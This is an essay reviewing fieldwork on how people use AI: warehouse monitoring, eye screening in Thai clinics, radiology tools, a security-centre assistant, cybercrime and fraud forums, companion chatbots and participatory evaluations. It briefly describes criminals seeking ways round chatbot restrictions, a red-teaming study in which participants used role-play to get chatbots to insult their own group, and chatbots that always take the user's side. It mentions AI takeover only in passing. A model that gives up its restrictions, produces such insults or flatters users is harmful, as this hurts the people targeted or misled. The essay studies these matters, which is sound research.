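Workers had developed what they called "tricks" for dealing with the system. Cheon and Erickson think these are similar to what the sociologist Michael Burawoy saw while working in a factory, where his colleagues treated their quotas as a game. Winning relieved the boredom and gave them some satisfaction, but it also made them work harder for the company. Most of the warehouse tricks help keep the rate high, which is what managers want, so Amazon has little reason to stop this form of resistance. Cheon and Erickson also mention research in which women doing gig work felt safer because a platform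 was tracking them, so workers don't always experience surveillance as a harm.

This study is weak on the first of the three questions because all its evidence about the warehouses comes from what workers wrote or said. Workers who join an online community to talk about their job may be unhappier than other workers, and 13 of the 16 interviewees were in their twenties. Still, people in a dozen states who had never worked together described the system in much the same way, and it's hard to see why they would invent the detail about empty containers. Cheon already used the cheaper methods, reading forums and conducting interviews, but she spent more time on them so she could learn the jargon and find people who would trust her.

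### Blurred photographs in Thailand

Some of the clearest results come from medicine, before chatbots. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Google had developed a system to detect this damage in photographs of the eye. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied what happened when nurses in Thailand began to use it. The researchers regularly visited 11 clinics over eight months to interview the nurses and watch them screen patients.

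If an image was blurred or had dark areas, the system might classify it as ungradable, and under the original rules the patient then had to see an eye specialist. This precaution was sensible on paper, but lighting varied between clinics and affected image quality, and a nurse might disagree with the system's classification. For the patient, an unnecessary referral could mean a journey, a missed day's work and the fear of going blind.

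*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the team changed the rules during the trial so that specialists reviewed ungradable photographs together with the patient's records before deciding whether a referral was necessary. The fieldwork also found that, with the system's help, a nurse could identify a likely case on the spot and refer the patient sooner.

This case does well on the three questions. Researchers watched the screening themselves, and a test on clear photographs would not have shown the problem. A cheaper method would have found part of it. The software could easily count the images it rejected, and Google could have seen from a high count at one clinic that something was wrong there. Somebody had to visit the clinic to learn that the lighting was to blame and how a rejection affected the patient, although a few visits might have been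 enough. The researchers were studying Google's own product in partnership with the health ministry, which is a reason to read their account of its benefits with some care. It is probably also why they could get the rules changed so quickly.

Google's system later did well in a 2022 study in Thailand, detecting 91.4% of the patients who needed a referral and correctly clearing 95.4% of those who didn't, according to the review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*. It has also screened more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, and *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* describes a check of its accuracy after roughly that many patients. Beede and her colleagues had found a fixable fault in how the clinics used the system. Accuracy figures like those from Thailand might not reveal such a fault, depending on how researchers count photographs the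 system refuses to grade.

### Three departments, three tools

A more accurate system helps only if doctors make good use of its answers. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is an ethnographic study of radiologists at a large US hospital. One department used an AI tool to look for lung cancer, another for breast cancer, and a third to estimate the age of children's bones. In all three, the tool's results often differed from the doctor's first impression and came without an explanation, which left doctors less certain.

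Only the lung cancer specialists regularly used the results to improve their own judgment. Although they were overworked, they took the time to work out how the tool's answer related to what they knew. In the other two departments, doctors either ignored the tool or accepted its answer without much thought. The hospital could have described all three departments as having "a human in the loop", but the description would have meant very little in those two.

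Lebovitz and colleagues attribute the difference to the doctors' habits of questioning the tool. But each department had its own task, and doctors may simply think harder about a suspected tumour than about the age of a bone. A study of three departments in one hospital can't separate the two explanations. A log of first and final diagnoses would have cost much less to collect than fieldwork and would have shown how often doctors changed their minds, but not whether a doctor who agreed with the tool had thought before agreeing.

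Anichini and Natali (2024) later made a related criticism after looking at two AI detection tools in clinical use. They objected to the usual practice of judging the tools by comparing their performance with that of humans, which leaves out much of how radiologists interpret an image, including what they know about the patient. Knowable Magazine reports that AI now matches or exceeds physicians' performance in radiology, while the number of radiologists keeps growing. Accepting a tool's answer without much thought does less damage when the tool is usually right, but doctors who rarely find mistakes may also stop looking for them.

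### Fourteen months on shift

Researchers seldom do the work they study, and even plans to stay close to it can change. In *From Early Adoption to Sustained Use* (2026), a study of developers at small Italian software firms, a researcher originally planned to spend time alongside developers during their daily tasks. The fieldwork, over two months in late 2024, instead combined scheduled sessions with observation and informal conversations.

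In *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral students trained as analysts in the security centre of a large US university and worked regular shifts there for about 14 months. Staff at the centre investigate alerts about possible break-ins to the university's computers. Most alerts are false alarms, but someone has to check each one. The students found that they spent much of a shift copying a value from one browser tab, pasting it into another and waiting, and only a small part of it deciding whether an alert was real.

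So they built an AI assistant to do the copying. It collects the evidence and drafts a report, which the analyst can check, correct or ignore. It can read the centre's systems but not change them. In the last four months, the students invited experienced colleagues to try it. They reused its output in their final reports in more than 90% of cases. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50% of their time, though this estimate relies on analysts' own accounts of how long the work took before.

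The students also learned that accuracy was not enough to get people to use the assistant. Analysts remained responsible for closing each case, so they wanted to be able to check a draft quickly. They used the assistant much more once it set out the evidence the way they would have, with screenshots of the pages it had consulted. Banstola and colleagues describe this preference as an implicit signal that the two students noticed because they worked there. A benchmark of correct answers would have missed it, and an interviewer might have missed it too if the analysts had never put it into words.

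The study reports little about harm, and its design made harm hard to find. The students were assessing their own invention, and its users were volunteers who sat beside them. Like Kang and Zhang's figure, the 90% figure doesn't show whether the reused text was correct. Banstola and colleagues also found that analysts trusted the assistant more after rewriting its instructions, and they present this as good news. It may be, but the rewriting shows only that the analysts preferred the new drafts, and a report can follow the layout an analyst prefers and still be wrong. A researcher with no stake in the assistant could have agreed with the managers to put a few false findings in the drafts, then counted how many the analysts caught.

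## Can fieldwork reach misuse and use that people hide?

A doctor may let a researcher watch while she corrects an AI-drafted note. Someone who uses AI to defraud strangers almost certainly won't agree to be watched, because he is afraid of the police. A person who confides in a chatbot because he is lonely may also refuse, though he may only be afraid of looking foolish. Some employees who use AI without telling their managers hide it from researchers too. In the case of fraud, the researcher can't solve the problem by taking part herself.

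### What fraudsters tell each other

Many criminals ask for advice on forums that the public can read. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "AI". They kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. They used software to group the threads by topic and track the topics over time. Two researchers then read about 3,200 threads closely, and one of them also went through more than 20,000 others and spent around five hours browsing the forums directly.

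Hughes and colleagues call this extra reading the immersive, ethnographic part of their work. But they did not join the discussions or interview any members, so they studied online traces rather than doing participant observation.

AI had spread mainly where criminals had already automated their work. Members used it to fill spam websites that earn money from advertising, to run fake social media accounts and to keep up some kinds of romance scam. Each page or message earns very little, so people need to produce many of them cheaply, which AI helps them do. But members said the work still took a lot of editing and supervision, and returns were falling. Many people now read Google's AI summaries instead of visiting websites, including spam sites, and some romance scammers complained that they were losing victims to chatbots.

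Beginners gained little from AI. Sellers advertised chatbots without safety restrictions, supposedly built for crime, and many members asked for free access, but the researchers saw no significant evidence that beginners had used one to learn the trade or build a working tool. People who could already program saved time, mostly on ordinary software. Beginners needed less help with code because they could already get ready-made scripts from other members. Many also valued the company and wanted to learn from people they could get to know and impress. One member complained about AI-generated posts, writing, "I come here for human interaction." The wording is approximate because Hughes and colleagues altered every quotation to protect the writer.

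These findings are a problem for threat models, meaning accounts of who might attack and how, that look only at what an AI model can do. Hughes and colleagues argue that a beginner needs more than a chatbot that can write malicious code. The beginner has to know what to ask for and notice when the answer is wrong. The result has to be better than the scripts already in circulation and make money before defenders or competitors catch up. Readers overlook these steps when they conclude from a laboratory demonstration that beginners will soon be producing malicious code with chatbots. Evaluators who look only at capability can also miss harms such as spam websites. A test of hacking skill would give no warning of these, because a model needs little skill to write a thousand dull pages.

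A red-teamer who gets past a chatbot's restrictions shows that they can fail, but not whether a criminal would think the effort worthwhile. From late 2024, forum members complained that ways round the restrictions were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues, who are otherwise very critical of the AI industry, took this as compelling evidence that restrictions make large-scale abuse harder.

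Silence is the hardest thing to interpret. The researchers found no market for AI tools to run the routine business of cybercrime, and they argue that if such tools worked well, somebody would be selling them or writing guides. This argument is plausible for anything a criminal can profitably sell, but less convincing for a method that stops working once others copy it. One forum member remarked that the few who succeed don't want attention. Hughes and colleagues also noticed that discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, possibly because the methods had begun to work and people no longer needed to ask. Since a quiet forum can mean either that a technique failed or that members have mastered it, a researcher has to read the older threads to tell which.

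They later added a second sample, which runs to 10 July 2026. From January of that year, many members started using Anthropic's Claude for coding, much as programmers elsewhere did. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. People often announced a finished program and then found that they couldn't make money from it. AI models have become much better at hacking since the sample ended. If beginners struggled partly because they couldn't spot a model's mistakes, they may do better with models that make fewer.

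The paper opens by arguing that the real threats are different from an AI system breaking loose and seizing infrastructure. Forum threads are poor evidence for that claim, because a system acting on its own would not need to ask forum members for advice, and one capable group could do enormous damage without changing how the other members earn their money.

### A fraud forum on the dark web

Counting mentions of AI shows a similar pattern. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments, dating from February 2018 to January 2026, from nine communities on Dread, a large English-language dark web forum. They sorted the communities by the stage of fraud their members discuss, from technical preparation to laundering the money.

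Only 1,102 of these posts and comments, or 0.30%, mentioned AI, and more than nine in ten of those came after ChatGPT's release. One hacking community produced 62% of the mentions. The communities about banks and money laundering produced eight between them, the first 18 months after the release. Sundriyal and colleagues write in their abstract that AI "saturates" the communities where people build up knowledge, which is a strong word for a topic that came up in about one in a hundred contributions even in the hacking community. But their search terms did not include the word "AI" on its own, so they probably missed some mentions.

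They acknowledge that they can't tell why people in the later stages say so little about AI. These people may have little use for it, may not have adopted it yet, or may prefer not to discuss it where others can read. The last explanation is worth taking seriously because, as their introduction notes, the FBI logged more than 22,000 complaints about fraud involving AI in 2025, with reported losses of over $893 million. Victims can be wrong about whether a fraudster used AI, but they would have to be wrong very often for the near-silence on Dread to mean that fraudsters in general rarely used it.

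Both studies have the most evidence about the people who talk most. On Dread, 8.8% of accounts wrote almost half of all the content, while the typical account outside that group contributed twice and was gone within a day. People who only read leave no trace. Hughes and colleagues' evidence is thinnest for the groups that could do the most harm. They could not see invite-only groups, and they learned little about faked video in commercial fraud, which they suspect is the work of more professional criminals.

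### What people hide out of embarrassment

Private use of chatbots is usually legal, and a patient researcher can find people willing to talk about it. The most sustained study, *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026), followed people in the United States who used general-purpose chatbots at least once a week for emotional support. The researchers, most of them at Data & Society, interviewed 18 people at the start of the six-month study. Eight then kept a diary for four weeks, recording which chatbot they used, why, and what happened. Seven joined focus groups, and eight gave a final interview.

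Most participants did not set out to get emotional support from a chatbot. They began with work, school assignments or planning, and gradually moved to relationships, venting and distress, often without noticing. One person couldn't remember how the shift had started, and noticed it only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" Many never decided to turn to a chatbot for support, so a survey asking why they chose to would start from a false assumption.

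The interviews also made it harder to say that these people relied on a chatbot too much. Some had lost their insurance or couldn't afford a therapist. Others had friends but didn't want to be the one who always complains. One participant said, "I actually do wish I had somebody to talk this through." This person might well have rated the chatbot highly on a satisfaction scale, since it was the only listener available. Participants also worried about dependence and about a chatbot that always took their side, but several kept using it.

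The study is weaker evidence about how the drift happens. Everybody in it was already using a chatbot for support when the researchers met them, so the researchers had to rely on participants' memories of moving from homework help to emotional support. The opening interviews alone might have been enough to find that shift.

For *Tinged with Heartbreak* (2026), Anna Hollis, a doctoral researcher in Belfast, exchanged emails and messages with just one person from May to October 2025. "Andrea" was an autistic businesswoman she had met through a Reddit forum for users of the companion app Replika. Writing suited Andrea, which was one reason she had liked the app. She described her Replika companion, Xander, as her first real friend in decades. Then an update changed his way of speaking, his gender and his memory, and a later reset left only his name.

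Andrea grieved, and tried not to cry in front of her husband. She refused to delete Xander and kept paying for subscriptions she had tried to get refunded. In the company's records, she might have looked like a loyal customer with a billing complaint. Evaluators could also have scored the updated model higher than the old one in every respect and missed the harm, which came from the change itself and from how much she had depended on Xander staying the same.

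It was already clear without ethnography that updates upset people. Replika users were sharing advice on how to get their companions back, and when OpenAI introduced a colder version of ChatGPT in August 2025, the company retreated within a week under pressure from users. The six months of correspondence added what Andrea was hiding at home. But Hollis could verify very little of what Andrea told her, including basic facts about who Andrea was, and one case can't show how many others feel as she did.

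Students, by contrast, hide their AI use because other people might think less of them. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) reports interviews with 19 computing students, most of whom concealed their AI use from classmates and instructors. They closed tabs or dimmed their screens. One switched tabs near a professor out of embarrassment. Eight felt able to be open around some people, such as close friends or others who used AI openly. Students felt guilty about hiding their use but still didn't admit to it.

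A researcher watching in the library would have trouble identifying hidden AI use. She might see a student's screen go dark without knowing why, and he may have dimmed it because she walked past. She would learn more by becoming someone he doesn't hide his use from, but that could take months. A questionnaire is quicker, and *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of Students' AI Use Concealment Intention* (2026) uses one to study how the intention to conceal AI use relates to factors such as stigma and unclear rules. However, students who intend to hide their use may not follow through, and others may hide it without having planned to.

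### Getting close enough

One way researchers can gain the trust of people who use AI companions is to get to know them before asking to see any chats. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI as young adults, changed the order of its procedure to do this. Twelve participants agreed to take part in a diary study, and another handed over a complete log. They might well have refused a stranger who asked for the same material on the first day.

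Unlike fraud, companion use is something researchers can also try themselves. *The AI companion who cares* combines a study of Replika's Reddit forum with an account of its author's own use of the app. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) interviewed 30 people in intimate relationships with AI, and two of its researchers had experimented with such relationships themselves. They say they want to do research with the community rather than about it, and to understand people without judging them. This approach may reassure people who expect ridicule, but it could also make harm harder to notice, especially harm that community members have learned to explain away.

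Observing a community can change whom a researcher decides to study. Before she began her interviews, Iliana Depounti observed several online Replika communities and saw that women were keen members, many of whom felt unheard. Most earlier research on companion chatbots had concentrated on men. This helped persuade Depounti and Natale to interview 20 women for *Wild dreams and small routines* (2025). A survey of the users whom earlier researchers had in mind could have overlooked women again, even with a much larger sample.

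### Consent, the law and witnessed harm

Hughes and colleagues could not ask every forum member for consent. They relied on British Society of Criminology guidelines, which allow researchers to study publicly accessible communities without consent, particularly when they are interested in collective patterns rather than individuals. This is reasonable for open forums, but people who post under invented names expect to stay anonymous, so the researchers did not name the forums or try to identify anyone. Sundriyal and colleagues went further and published no distinctive quotations.

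This protection makes the researchers' interpretations harder to check. Geertz could build an argument on exactly what the Balinese meant by *lek*, but a reader of altered quotations can't be sure that any particular word was the original writer's. Outsiders also can't look up the original to see whether the interpretation is fair. Both groups of researchers instead offer other academics controlled access to their data, which allows some checking.

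Silently reading a public forum is a mild form of covert observation, but joining one under a false identity is much more serious because the researcher deceives people who may come to trust her. If she announces herself on a fraud forum, members may ban her or mislead her. Sundriyal and colleagues created no accounts and contacted nobody, so they didn't have to choose between deception and disclosure. Depounti and Natale got permission from the companion forums' moderators before advertising for participants, although Depounti had already been observing the communities.

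The law sets a firmer limit. A researcher who helps with a fraud to understand it may be committing a crime, and even possessing stolen card details can be an offence in some places. Her notes could also become evidence against the people in them. Whether she can refuse to hand them over depends on the country, so she shouldn't promise absolute confidentiality without legal advice. It is safest not to collect sensitive material at all. Sundriyal and colleagues gathered no private messages, financial credentials or information that would identify victims. They also planned to share their overall findings with law enforcement before publication. An ethnographer who had spent a year winning members' trust could hardly do that without telling the members.

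Neither group explains what it would have done if it had read about a particular victim who was about to lose money. This problem rarely comes up with old threads, but it does with living informants. If a fraudster mentions next week's target, the researcher can warn somebody and lose her informant, or stay quiet and let a stranger be defrauded. Companion research raises a similar problem when a participant writes that he wants to die. The researcher should decide beforehand what she will pass on and to whom, and tell people this before they agree to take part, even though some will then tell her less.

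Consent given at the start may also stop being enough. Hollis kept checking that Andrea still agreed to the research as their correspondence went on. That matters with someone who is grieving, because she may later confide things she didn't expect to discuss when she first agreed.

Researchers face risks too. Hughes and colleagues mention distressing material and a small chance of harassment by forum members, and their group had access to mental health support. A participant observer would be easier to find and would have less distance from what she saw.

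### How common is it?

Finding a kind of use doesn't establish how common it is, which is difficult to measure even with a proper survey. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with AI. Shimabukuro (2026) compares this with a Pew Research Center survey in which 10% of adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. The surveys don't necessarily contradict each other, because the 27% includes much lighter uses. Shimabukuro points out that a clinician wouldn't regard asking for a funny poem about the cat as companionship.

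Fieldwork can help define what counts as companionship. Vecchione and colleagues found people who came to chatbots for practical help and ended up confiding in them, and such people may not think of this as "companionship" when a survey offers them the word. Most of the 18 participants started confiding without planning to, but the researchers chose people who already relied on chatbots for support, so that proportion can't be used to estimate how many ordinary users will do the same.

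Surveys can also follow far more people over time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being through reduced contact with other people. The researchers used a statistical correction for the dropouts, but if the loneliest users were the most likely to drop out, no correction can fully recover their missing answers. An ethnographer also loses participants, but with only 18 she can phone those who stop responding.

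Nobody can survey fraudsters in this way, and counting their posts is a poor substitute. The 0.30% on Dread is AI's share of the conversation, which could be far from its share of the frauds. Members of other forums talked at length about criminal chatbots that hardly anyone seemed to find useful, while a fraudster who uses an ordinary chatbot every day may not think it worth mentioning. Prices may be more informative. Hughes and colleagues found people selling AI-generated fake nudes of real women, and suggest that researchers track what such services charge. A rising price could mean that developers' restrictions are making the images harder to produce, and a collapse could mean that anyone can now make their own.

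## What does it add to work with the people studied?

In most of the field studies so far, researchers watched or questioned people and then interpreted the results themselves. A few AI projects have tried to involve people more, by getting to know them well enough to converse, printing the conversation, or giving them a say over the findings. One is about how people use chatbots at work, two are about the outputs of AI models, and another is about the workers who label and check the data behind those models.

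### A studio away from the office

*Configuration Work* is the fullest attempt to study use in this way. Between September 2024 and March 2025, Gabriel Alcaras and Donato Ricci met regularly with eight Master's students at Sciences Po, whom they call co-inquirers. The students were also doing internships, consulting or research in fields such as law, economics and urban planning. The researchers paid the students and gave them professional accounts with the main chatbots.

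The students met in what Alcaras and Ricci call a studio, a room away from their employers where they could discuss the kind of chatbot use that workers tend to hide. Between meetings they worked through exercises in a 120-page workbook, such as annotating their old chatbot conversations or sending the same prompt to several models. By the end, the researchers had 30 hours of recorded meetings, 8 hours of interviews, 400 pages of written notes and more than 600 conversations that the students had donated.

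Those conversations are usage logs, but the researchers had the users in the room to explain them, which log analysts almost never do. However, the researchers did not watch the students at their jobs, so the study is closer to a long series of group interviews than to fieldwork.

Alcaras and Ricci found that the students had to put a lot of effort into making a general-purpose chatbot useful for a particular job. They call this effort "configuration work" and describe four consequences.

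The students had to divide their work into units the chatbot could handle, a process the researchers call discretization. Alice, a legal intern, had to break what she thought of as a single task into a series of small steps. Managers and engineers have traditionally divided up work like this before automating it, but with a chatbot the worker has to do it herself while she is trying to get the job done.

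Using the chatbot also added clutter, because the students had to write prompts and check answers. Alcaras and Ricci had expected some of them to enjoy trying to get better answers from it, but none did. Tobias got into the habit of adding "this is very important for my work" to his prompts. He couldn't tell whether it helped, but it let him feel he had made enough effort.

Over the months, the students adjusted to the chatbot. Many began by treating it as a fellow expert and ended up talking to it as they would to a novice. Its mistakes bothered them less than the fact that, unlike an intern, it didn't learn from them. But some also found it reassuring. Charlotte got nervous before phone calls, especially in English, her second language, so she asked ChatGPT to write her a script. She often barely looked at it, but having it calmed her. She called this kind of use "silly work".

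Finally, the work became less satisfying, a change Alcaras and Ricci call desaturation. Guillaume said that routine tasks he had never found boring became boring once he used a chatbot for them. Constance, an economist, remembered that getting her code to run had once felt like "a real event". Now she felt like an interface for code that somebody had already written.

### Which findings needed the students' help?

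Ordinary interviews would probably have uncovered the splitting of tasks and the clutter. People readily complain about having to explain everything to a chatbot and then check what it wrote, and the NHS doctors made similar complaints about their note-taker. Someone reading only the logs could have seen a legal question spread over many prompts, but not that Alice had thought of it as one task.

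The loss of satisfaction was clearest in the last session, after six months. The passage of time may have done more than collaboration to reveal it, since Ye's interviewees also spoke of strain when they looked back on their work. The workbook may also have contributed to the loss, because anyone who spends months annotating their own prompts is likely to get tired of prompting. The study had no comparison group of students who used chatbots without the exercises.

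"Silly work", Charlotte's name for turning to ChatGPT for reassurance, is the best argument for the studio. She thought other professionals would judge her for needing notes before a phone call, and she told the group about it in what Alcaras and Ricci describe as a moment of vulnerability. Constance and Agnès had written about the same habit in their private logs. An analyst sorting the 600 conversations would probably have filed Charlotte's request under drafting or language help. An evaluator could have scored ChatGPT's script for accuracy and tone, but its quality hardly mattered because she often didn't use it.

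Alcaras and Ricci also circulated draft texts for the students to annotate, then held a meeting to discuss them. They say this allowed the students to contest or extend their interpretations, but they don't report anything that the students changed. The students may have agreed with everything, or they may have been reluctant to argue with the people paying them.

The vocabulary suggests who did the interpreting. "Silly work" is Charlotte's phrase, and so is the image of a chatbot as a window too small to fit one's job through. "Discretization" and "desaturation" are clearly the researchers' words. In Geertz's terms, the students supplied experience-near concepts and the researchers experience-distant ones. This is a sensible division of labour, but it is far from shared authority.

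Eight students at an elite Paris university are not typical workers, and their complaints concern the chatbots of 2024 and early 2025. Alcaras and Ricci say that later groups, one of them made up of mid-career artists and cultural producers, support their findings. Google's charitable arm helped fund the project, though the results are unfavorable to chatbots.

### Who decides what counts as a bad output?

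In *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) applied Ryle and Geertz's distinction between thick and thin description to AI-generated images. The four researchers, all at Google, worked with 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India. The participants wrote prompts about places and events they knew, commented individually on the resulting images, and then discussed them in four-hour workshops.

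Many existing tests measure how closely an image resembles a reference, or count how often a model produces a stereotype. The participants did find plain mistakes. The model could not reproduce the shape of the Lotus Tower, Sri Lanka's tallest structure. But many of their complaints were about pictures in which an evaluator could check each object and find nothing wrong. One Sri Lankan noticed that the pictures never included a beach, although the country is an island. A participant in Pakistan objected to a picture of women wearing jewellery at the Press Club, because women go there to protest and these women looked as if they had come for a picnic. Another was annoyed that every Pakistani man had a beard.

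Qadri and colleagues sorted the complaints into five types: incorrect objects, missing elements, details too general or from the wrong subculture, combinations that make no social sense, and unwelcome connotations. A benchmark for incorrect objects would be fairly easy to build, and perhaps one for missing elements too. Unwelcome connotations would be much harder to test for, partly because people couldn't always say what bothered them, and some could only say that "there's a vibe".

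The participants also disagreed with each other. In Pakistan, one thought that pictures of women should show the culture rather than a small minority, while another wanted at least one image in four to show a woman from "a modern society". They argued about whether AI should leave electricity poles out of its pictures. Averaging their ratings would have hidden these disagreements. Participants found that they knew less about their own country than they had assumed. One described egg contests at the spring festival of Nauroz in Skardu, in northern Pakistan, and another had never heard of people celebrating Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi. If a company hires only one Pakistani annotator to check its pictures of Pakistan, it could miss such differences in opinion and knowledge.

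In *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026), who work at Microsoft, built a benchmark with people it was meant to protect. More than 100 people with disabilities joined five one-hour online workshops, where they described how AI models had failed them. From these workshops, and from red-teaming several models, the team developed 12 categories of harm, including dangerous advice, pity and answers that reinforce a mental health problem. One test prompt is a question about how a blind person can cook an egg without seeing it. A filter for abusive language would let through an answer that suggests touching the hot pan, because the answer insults no one.

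Contributors with disabilities had "effective veto power" over the categories. The team left out any supposed harm that the people it would affect didn't recognise as meaningful. The paper doesn't make clear how many of the workshop participants held this veto, or list any category that they rejected. The team also kept a category only if testers could observe it in a model's outputs, which makes sense for a benchmark but excludes indirect effects. If people with disabilities had worried that relatives would stop helping them once a chatbot could, the benchmark would have excluded that harm, however many of them shared the worry.

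Four annotators with disabilities helped to judge 525 answers from three models. Two people rated each answer, and they disagreed on 143, more than a quarter. In the pity category, they agreed on what was harmful barely more often than chance. People with disabilities had a strong influence on the categories, but a fifth person settled the disagreements. That person had experience of red-teaming but not of disability, and flagged fewer of the subtle harms than annotators with relevant experience did.

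By the final count, 23.6% of the answers were harmful. A general filter for harmful content flagged only 1% of the answers that the annotators had labelled harmful, and a hate-speech filter flagged 2%. This is unusually direct evidence that existing tools can miss a harm, because the team named the tools and ran them on the same answers. But these filters were designed for overt abuse, and a capable AI model given the 12 categories might do much better. The result also supports collaboration rather than fieldwork, since the workshops took five hours in all and the researchers didn't have to live with the participants.

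### Workers who write the research themselves

Researchers usually speak "about data workers", the people who label data and moderate content for AI companies, instead of with them, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Data Workers' Inquiry* page. The project therefore hired data workers as researchers. In *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research*, Miceli, Dinika and colleagues report that 25 workers from ten countries investigated their own workplaces between 2023 and 2025. The project paid each of them €35 an hour, about what a new researcher earns at a German university, for 50 to 70 hours. They also had a budget to pay the colleagues they interviewed. They chose their own questions and formats, and hold authorship of the 21 resulting works, which include podcasts, comics and animated films. The organisers provided training, an adviser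 for each worker and a legal check before publication.

The inquiry mostly concerns the labour conditions behind AI, which no test of a finished model can detect, because a chatbot gives the same answers whether or not the people who labelled its data earned a decent wage.

In *The Emotional Labor Behind AI Intimacy*, Michael Geoffrey Asia (2025) describes a job he did that an outside ethnographer could hardly have observed. He had trained for the air cargo business in Nairobi but couldn't find work in it, and ended up chatting with lonely strangers under invented identities for five US cents a message. He played three to five characters at a time, and other workers took over the same characters on other shifts. A non-disclosure agreement prevented him from telling his wife about the work, though she slept three metres away while he typed declarations of love to other people. Once, when the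 platform asked him to prove that he wasn't a bot, he panicked and insisted that he was a real woman.

His account is strong evidence about the job and what it did to him, but weaker evidence about the job's purpose. He says in the preface that much of his work consisted of impersonating and training AI companions, but later writes that he suspected this and the company never confirmed it. Users may have thought they were talking to a machine, his messages may have trained one, or it may simply have been a dishonest chat service. He couldn't have found out from his dashboard, and interviewing seven colleagues didn't settle the question because the company hadn't told them either.

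Geertz argued that anthropologists can't hand over the job of author. Miceli and colleagues gave that job to workers, who then faced the difficulties he described. Asia had to choose which of his colleagues' words to print. Botlhokwa Ranta, who interviewed migrant women working as content moderators in Kenya, sometimes felt overwhelmed by the responsibility of doing them justice, so the organisers helped her structure her text. Miceli and colleagues admit that each time they helped in this way, they risked diluting the worker's own voice.

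Ranta's inquiry also helped people directly, where an ordinary research project might only have recorded their situation. She learned that a group of migrant workers had lost their jobs and were stranded in Nairobi, many of them in debt and with visas about to expire. She and the organisers set up a fund that paid for 11 women to get passports and fly home.

*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa in an Era of Digital Apartheid* (2025) divided the work more evenly. For seven months, members of a content moderators' union held weekly online meetings with a partner organisation, PersonalData.IO, to map the companies in the industry and design a survey. Among other things, the group changed the survey's wage brackets to match local pay. The correction was small, but they made it before anyone had filled in the survey. A researcher in Europe might have chosen brackets that put nearly every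 worker in the lowest one.

### What it costs the participants

Collaboration can hurt the people it is supposed to benefit. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, asked 20 South Koreans to spend 45 minutes trying to make chatbots insult people like themselves. All were students or graduates of universities outside the Seoul area, a group many Koreans look down on. They judged 52 of their 82 attempts successful. One man had worked as a private tutor and had heard that parents preferred tutors from prestigious universities. He told a chatbot to play a parent who interviews a tutor like him and then gossips about the tutor to a friend.

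Participants' distress rose sharply between the start and the end of the task. They also became more conscious of stigma and felt worse about their group's standing, although their self-esteem as individuals did not change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions such as a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that their future might not turn out well, and the researchers recommended follow-up support for them. This happened even though a counselling psychologist had helped to plan the study and the researchers had turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma.

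Yet 14 participants wanted more time, and many felt they were doing something useful. One said of AI's moral progress that "these wounds have to accumulate". Whether the pain does any good depends on a developer acting on the results. The study also can't show that the pain was necessary. Outsiders might have found the same insults and been less hurt by them, but none attempted the same task.

Participants also give up time, often for little or no money. The Korean participants received $38 for a session of two hours or more. *The urban right to AI* (2026) notes that many participatory projects depend on training, translation and sustained pay. These need funding, and the leader of the Data Workers' Inquiry recalls on its website that funders "nodded politely" until they realised that it wasn't another "responsible AI" project.

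People can do all this work and change nothing. Critics call the worst cases "participation washing", which *RelAItionship Building* (2025) describes as participation that benefits designers at participants' expense and manufactures consent for undemocratic decisions. This can happen unintentionally. If a company invites people in after it has set its goals and collected its data, there may be little left for them to decide. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites a 2023 review that placed projects on a scale from only informing people to giving them control, and found most of them toward the lower end.

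Better record-keeping won't necessarily help. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) argues that institutions that carefully log and measure participation still decide what counts as a contribution, and become more efficient at filtering out whatever doesn't fit their categories. For example, a hospital could report that 60 patients attended its meetings about the AI note-taker, but file their unease about being overheard under "general comments".

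The participants may also not represent everyone affected. Microsoft's team recruited through a disability employee network, which is unlikely to reach people whose disabilities keep them out of work. The Data Workers' Inquiry recruited only workers already involved in organising, partly because they would know how to handle the risks. This is a good way to protect people, but it leaves out workers who are content with their jobs and those too frightened to join anything. Even the organised workers didn't see themselves as one group. Some moderators in Kenya called themselves tech workers, moderators in Germany insisted they were data workers, and a group of freelance labellers thought moderators had it easier than they did.

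### When people deny the harm

An awkward problem in this kind of research is that participants and researchers may disagree about what is harmful. In the Korean study, many participants classed an answer as safe because it rested on statistics, even though it upset them. They thought a professional evaluator should put her feelings aside. One participant said the chatbot's factual manner "left me feeling helpless and full of despair". A researcher watching her could reasonably conclude that such answers do harm, even though many participants classed them as safe.

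On Geertz's view, the researcher could write this even if the participants objected, as long as she took responsibility for it. She should present her evidence and report their disagreement.

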